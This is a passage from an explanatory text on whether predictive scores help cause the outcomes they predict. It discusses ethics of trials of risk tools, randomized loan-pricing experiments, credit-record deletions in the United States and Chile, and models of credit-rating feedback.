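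Withholding a real prediction raises the same question as the hold-out groups discussed earlier, and the answer again depends on whether anyone yet knows that the system helps. The county in Grimon and Mills's trial made the scores available for every family after the trial ended. According to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), Dane County began printing the scores for all eligible defendants in custody on 3 January 2020, four years before the final results. If it had kept randomising in the meantime, it would have got a more precise answer without denying anyone a proven benefit.

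The people the predictions are about seldom get a say in these trials. The trials in Dane County and Utah relied on defendants not knowing whether the judge had seen their scores, and many families in the child-protection trial never learned that anyone had reported them. Asking for consent could change the behaviour the researchers want to measure. This makes outside review and a rule for stopping early if one group does clearly worse more important. Harvard's review board approved the Dane County trial.

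The size of the test also matters ethically. With 1,250 people per group and a difference of 5 percentage points, about 62 people miss the better outcome because of the test. If the institution would otherwise give the worse prediction to all 10,000 people it serves each year, 500 of them would miss the better outcome every year, and the institution wouldn't find out. A test with 613 people per group harms half as many, but it has an even chance of missing the effect, and an institution that took a finding of no effect as proof of safety might have been better off without the test.

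Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that it may be wrong to deploy a model at all if its effect is too subtle to detect with an acceptable experiment or by any other method. This seems too strict as a general rule, because a lender can tolerate an effect of a tenth of a percentage point that it can never measure. The suggestion is more persuasive in intensive care, where even a small effect may cause deaths.

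Sometimes the comparison comes from an accident rather than a deliberate experiment. In one large American county, the case-management software could display child-protection scores in morning screening sessions but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) used this fault to study about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. They compared how decisions in the two sessions changed after the scores were introduced, which is valid only if morning and afternoon decisions would have changed in the same way without the scores.

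## Whether credit scores help cause the defaults they predict

A bad credit score helps cause the default it predicts only if it worsens the terms a borrower gets and those terms make her less likely to repay. Worse terms can mean a higher price, a lower limit or a refusal. Most studies test only one of these steps, so estimating the whole effect means combining results from different countries.

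Ordinary lending records overstate the effect, as with the invented lender's two groups, because lenders charge risky borrowers more. One South African lender normally charged its safest customers 7.75% a month and its riskiest 11.75%.

Setting prices at random solves that problem, but people still see the price before they decide whether to borrow, and a high price may put off careful borrowers while desperate ones accept it. Defaults would then be more common at the high price even if the price didn't change how anyone repaid. Economists call this adverse selection. They call the effect of the loan's terms on a given borrower's repayment "moral hazard", though the name is misleading when the borrower simply can't afford the instalments.

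### Changing the price after people have accepted it

In *Observing Unobservables*, Karlan and Zinman (2009) separated the two effects by drawing interest rates at random more than once. The South African lender they worked with made small loans, mostly for four months, at about 200% a year. In 2003 it wrote to 57,533 former customers with good repayment records and offered each a randomly chosen rate. 5,028 applied, and the lender approved 4,348. Borrowers learned the rate they would actually pay only after approval, and in 41% of cases it was lower than the one in the letter. The lender also promised a randomly chosen 47% of customers that they would keep their new rate on further loans for a year if they repaid on time.

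Among borrowers who accepted the same offer, only chance determined who got a lower contract rate, so any difference in repayment must come from the rate. Some borrowers with the same contract rate had accepted a high offer and others a low one, so any difference in repayment between these two groups must come from who was willing to accept each offer.

| Measure of default | Average | Contract rate 1 point a month higher | Offer rate 1 point a month higher | Promise of cheap future loans |
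|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of debt past due | 9% | +0.5 (−0.1 to 1.1) | +0.5 (−0.1 to 1.1) | −1.9 (−3.9 to 0.1) |
| Share of months in arrears | 22% | +0.6 (0.0 to 1.2) | +0.2 (−0.4 to 0.8) | −2.8 (−5.0 to −0.6) |
| Account sent to collection | 12% | +0.1 (−0.9 to 1.1) | +0.7 (−0.3 to 1.7) | −2.5 (−4.9 to −0.1) |

The effects are in percentage points, with 95% intervals calculated from the paper's rounded standard errors. A higher contract rate seems to have made repayment slightly worse, but the evidence is weak. The promise of cheap future loans had a clearer effect, reducing default by 13% to 21%. Karlan and Zinman based their headline estimate, that moral hazard explains perhaps 13% to 21% of default, on this promise and not on the contract rate.

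A bad score might do harm in a similar way. A borrower who expects to pay the top rate next year no matter what she does has less reason to protect her record. The experiment did not test this directly, because nobody's prospects got worse.

The price effect may be small here because the sums were small. The typical loan was 1,000 rand, about a third of the borrower's monthly income. The average discount of 3.5 points a month saved at most 35 rand a month on such a loan, or about 1% of income. A higher rate on a car loan or mortgage could take up far more of a household's budget. All of these customers had also repaid earlier loans, so they were probably less likely than most to default because of a small change in price.

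### A price cut at a Chinese online lender

DeFusco, Tang and Yannelis (2021), in *Measuring the Welfare Cost of Asymmetric Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, analysed an experiment with a bigger difference in price. In early 2018 a Chinese lending platform offered 10,991 approved applicants a one-year loan, averaging about $900. Half were offered the usual price of 36% of the amount borrowed, and half were offered 21.5%. At the higher price, 58% accepted and about 13% of the promised payments were never made, compared with 65% and about 11% at the lower price. Each 10-percentage-point increase in price raised losses by about 1 percentage point, with an interval of 0.1 to 1.8.

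DeFusco and colleagues could not separate adverse selection from moral hazard, because applicants knew the price before they accepted, but their figures allow a rough check. For every hundred applicants, the unpaid debt came to about 7.5 loans' worth of payments at either price. Six or seven applicants in a hundred would borrow at the low price but not at the high one. If the price changed nobody's repayment, those applicants must have repaid practically everything they owed, while other borrowers failed to repay an eighth of what they owed. That is hard to believe, so the high price probably caused some of the losses. This isn't proof, because at the lower end of the interval those applicants need only have been slightly better payers than the rest.

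Raising the price by 10 points increased losses by about 0.6 points for applicants with the platform's best rating, compared with 1.3 points for everyone else. If the difference is real, high prices most harm the people who usually pay them, but with samples of this size it could easily be chance.

The platform charged all its customers the same total price, so a worse rating could lead to a smaller loan or a refusal but not a higher price. Even if prices affected repayment there, a bad score could not have caused the default it predicted by raising the customer's price.

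### What happened when credit bureaus deleted records

To measure how much scores affect credit terms, researchers look for cases in which someone's credit record changes but the person does not. One came in July 2017, when the three national American credit bureaus deleted all civil court judgments and about half of all tax liens from their files after a legal settlement about accuracy. In *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, Fulford and Nagypál (2020) studied the consequences using a sample of one in 48 American credit records. They cite an estimate that the most common change for people who had a judgment deleted was a 15-point rise in their credit score.

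Among people with scores of 700 or below, 11.8% had one of these public records. After a year, its removal had raised their chance of having a credit card by 2.3 percentage points, from 48.4%, and their chance of having a car loan by 1.3 points, from 31.4%. Limits on their existing cards rose by 7.9%. Another version of *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* reports smaller increases of 1.2 points for credit cards and 0.5 points for car loans. Either way, scores affect the terms people get, though a score change this small has only a modest effect. The data do not include interest rates, so they can't be used to measure how much cheaper credit became.

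These people's card debt also rose, by 14.7%. This complicates the idea of a self-fulfilling score, because a better score led to more debt, and more debt can lead to default. A bad score may therefore have two opposing effects. The higher price of credit makes repayment harder, but the lower limit stops the borrower from owing as much. A study of prices alone will miss the effect of the limit.

Chile deleted far more information in February 2012, when a new law made its credit bureaus stop reporting the defaults of 2.8 million people, 21% of all adults, whose unpaid debts came to less than about $5,000. Banks could still see defaults on bank loans through their regulator, but they could no longer see unpaid store cards, utility bills and bounced cheques. *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (Liberman, Neilson and colleagues, 2019) used records of nearly everyone who borrowed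 from a Chilean bank to estimate each person's risk of default with and without the deleted information. It then compared people whose estimated risk changed by at least 15% with people whose estimate barely changed.

| Estimated risk after the deletion | Share of borrowers | Change in new borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Fell by at least 15% | 16% | +11.8% |
| Rose by at least 15% | 53% | −6.4% |

Across the two groups, borrowing fell by 3.5%, or about $40 million over six months. People who had paid their debts lost credit because banks could no longer tell them from people who had not. The typical interest rate on small consumer loans rose from 26% to about 31%, while rates on large loans did not change. The comparison assumes that the deletion did not affect people whose estimated risk stayed the same. Liberman and colleagues tested this by comparing people in that group just above and below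 the $5,000 limit, and found no effect.

The deletion also provides a rough test of the whole chain from prediction to default. Before the deletion, about 10% of new borrowers in the first group and 4% in the second defaulted within six months. In a 2018 version of the paper, Liberman and colleagues report that default then fell slightly in the group that now looked safer and rose slightly in the group that now looked riskier. Self-fulfilling predictions would produce this pattern, but so would a change in who chose to borrow, and neither group's change in default was large enough to rule out chance. Six months is also a short time to detect defaults.

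Other countries routinely delete records after a fixed period. Liberman and colleagues cite several studies, including work by Will Dobbie and others on American bankruptcies, in which people borrowed more after a flag was removed from their file. Fulford and Nagypál describe a study of Sweden by Bos and Nakamura, which found that keeping bankruptcy records for a shorter time made lenders stricter at any given score but increased access to credit overall.

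Credit reports can also affect repayment because some American employers, landlords and insurers check them. A bad record could leave somebody without a job and therefore without the means to repay. Liberman and colleagues describe the evidence on jobs as mixed, citing Dobbie's work and a study by Marieke Bos, Emily Breza and Liberman.

### Company ratings with more than one right answer

Most consumer loans keep the same interest rate after the borrower signs. Companies often face a tighter feedback loop, because a loan contract may tie the interest rate to the company's current credit rating. In a 2002 survey by the rating agency Moody's, 87.5% of companies reported that their contracts contained a "rating trigger" of this kind. *Feedback effects of credit ratings* (Manso, 2013) models how such contracts affect a rating agency whose only goal is accuracy.

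In the model, a company's cash flow rises and falls at random. Its owners keep paying interest until cash flow drops to a level, D, at which their shares are no longer worth saving, and then they default. The agency sets standards, H, for the cash flow a company needs to get each grade. The standards are accurate if companies with a given grade default within a fixed period about as often as the grade implies.

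Suppose the agency raises H. Some companies drop a grade and pay more interest, so their owners default sooner and D rises. Default is now more likely at every level of cash flow, so the agency has to raise H again to stay accurate. An equilibrium is a pair of values that neither the agency nor the owners want to change. Manso finds the most lenient equilibrium by starting from the lowest possible standards and letting the two sides respond to each other until they settle. Starting from the highest standards leads to the harshest one. If both searches reach the same equilibrium, there is only one accurate way to rate the company. This is always the case when the interest rate does not depend on the rating.

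Lenient and harsh ratings can both be accurate when they end in different places, just as the invented lender's forecasts were self-consistent at both the high and the standard rate. In a numerical example in which cash flow tends to return to its average, bankruptcy costs about 10% of the value of the company's assets under the harsh ratings and almost nothing under the lenient ones. A small shock can also eliminate the lenient equilibrium, and a highly rated company may then suddenly fall several grades or default.

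After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Standard & Poor's, another agency, cited this circularity to explain why rating triggers did not usually affect its ratings, saying that "to lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". It corrected this position three years later. Moody's chose to test whether companies could survive if their triggers went off. Manso objects that a company may fail this test and still deserve a good rating, because it would default only if the agency downgraded it.

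He suggests that a small continuing fee from the company would lead an agency to choose the lenient ratings, because the fees stop if the company defaults. The fee has to be small compared with the value of the agency's reputation, or the agency has a reason to inflate the client's rating. Competition may not help. If contracts use the lower of two agencies' ratings, only the harsh equilibrium remains, because either agency can trigger the higher interest rate on its own.

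The model proves only that this can happen. Bayona, Peia and Vlahu, in *Credit ratings and investments*, tested ratings with feedback in a laboratory experiment. The ratings affected investment mainly by changing what investors believed about one another, rather than about the company. This mechanism is closer to the one in Merton's bank run than to that of a borrower struggling to pay her instalments.

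### Applicants who never got a loan

Selective labels limit these studies too. The South African lender refused half of its new applicants. In Chile, Liberman and colleagues trained their default predictions only on people who took out new loans, about 5% of whom had a new bank default within six months, compared with 8% of all borrowers in the main sample.

Lenders often estimate the missing outcomes, which is called *reject inference*. Suppose a thousand applicants have identical recorded features. A loan officer accepts 600 of them, and 10% of those default. The simplest kind of reject inference assumes that 10% of the other 400 would also have defaulted. If the officer turned them down because they gave evasive answers, the true figure might be 20%, which would put the rate for the whole thousand at 14%. A lender can allow for this by assuming that refused applicants are, say, twice as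 risky, but it can't learn from its records whether to double the rate or triple it. Those records are consistent with any rate from 6% to 46% for the whole thousand.

Another method is to check whether refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders. This gives real outcomes, but for loans on different terms. If another lender charged them much more and 25% defaulted, the first lender doesn't know how many would have defaulted at its own price.

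Missing and changed outcomes therefore need different corrections. To fill in missing outcomes, a lender has to accept some applicants it would normally refuse, preferably at random. To measure how its prices change outcomes, it has to vary the price among people it accepts. If it accepted a random sample of refused applicants at a single price, it would learn how they repay at that price, but not whether a lower price would help. Karlan and Zinman's random prices could not show how the refused half would have behaved.

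A refusal can also affect an applicant's other debts. In South Africa, informal moneylenders charged between 30% and 100% a month, so an applicant whom the lender turned down might have borrowed elsewhere on much worse terms. If she then had trouble repaying, the refusal would seem justified, even though it may have helped cause the trouble.

### How much of default the scores might cause

The Chinese experiment gives a rough idea of how self-fulfilling risk-based pricing could be. In the model that DeFusco and colleagues use, a lender breaks even when

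(1 + r)(1 − p) = 1 + c,

where r is the price of the loan, p is the share of promised payments that borrowers fail to make, and c is the lender's other costs, all but p as a share of the loan. In the experiment r averaged about 29% and p about 12%. At those values, a lender that expects losses to be 1 point higher has to raise its price by about 1.5 points. Since each point on the price added about 0.1 points to losses, each extra point of predicted loss would cause about 0.14 points of actual loss.

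So if one group of borrowers has losses 10 points higher than another, and the lender sets its prices to match, about 1.4 of those points come from the prices and the other 8.6 from differences between the borrowers. Given the experiment's margin of error, the prices could account for anywhere between 0.1 and 2.7 points. The invented lender's strength of 0.20 would put their share at 2 points, which is within that range but probably too high.

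The 1.4 figure is probably an overestimate of the effect of price, because it also includes any tendency of good payers to turn down expensive loans. The South African results, which isolate the effect of price, are consistent with an effect of this size or with no effect. But the calculation leaves out lower credit limits, refusals, lost jobs and the prospect of cheaper credit later, and a one-year loan of $900 may be a poor guide to a mortgage. The evidence supports a small self-fulfilling effect through price, but not the idea that scores create most of the risk they measure.

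With an effect this weak, an ordinary borrower is also unlikely to have two self-consistent scores, as Manso's companies can have two accurate ratings. For that to happen, each extra percentage point of predicted default risk would have to raise the actual risk by more than one point over some range, or loan terms would have to change suddenly at a cutoff.

### The case for charging risky borrowers more

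Banning high prices could leave risky borrowers without a loan, even if those prices cause some defaults. Suppose a lender's other costs come to 10% of each loan, and it expects to lose 5% of payments from one group and 25% from another. By the formula above, it breaks even at a price of about 16% for the first group and 47% for the second. If the law caps prices at 30%, the lender will refuse the second group.

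If instead the lender can't tell the groups apart, and they are the same size, it has to charge everyone about 29%. This helps the riskier borrowers, but some of the safer ones will decide the loan is no longer worth it. Losses per loan then rise, the lender raises the rate, and more of the safer borrowers leave.

Chile's experience fits this argument. Total borrowing fell after the deletion, and poorer borrowers with clean records lost the most, as banks could no longer distinguish them from poorer borrowers who had defaulted. In the United States, Fulford and Nagypál found that credit moved between groups of consumers, and they ruled out a large change in total credit.

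How much society gains from better information is less clear. Liberman and colleagues estimate that Chile's deletion did more harm than good overall, but DeFusco and colleagues point out that this estimate assumes interest rates don't affect repayment. If rates do affect it, some of the people who received cheaper credit also became less likely to default, a benefit the estimate leaves out. In the market they study, DeFusco and colleagues put the cost of lenders' missing information at no more than about 0.8% of the typical loan. Athreya, Tam and Young, in *A Quantitative Theory of Information and Unsecured Credit*, find that households' gains from better information are "positive but small".

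*Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* explains why total welfare can change so little when individuals gain or lose a lot. A small price rise transfers money from borrowers to others, and society loses only from the few loans that are no longer made. Removing past bankruptcies from credit reports therefore greatly helps the people who had them, at a low cost to society. This makes it reasonable to let old flags expire while still allowing lenders to price by risk, although other borrowers bear part of the cost.

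A lender can also reduce the harm without hiding any information. The South African customers who were promised low rates on future loans if they repaid defaulted less often than customers who paid the same rate without that promise. A lender could charge a risky new borrower more for her first loan and promise her a lower rate on the next one if she repays it.
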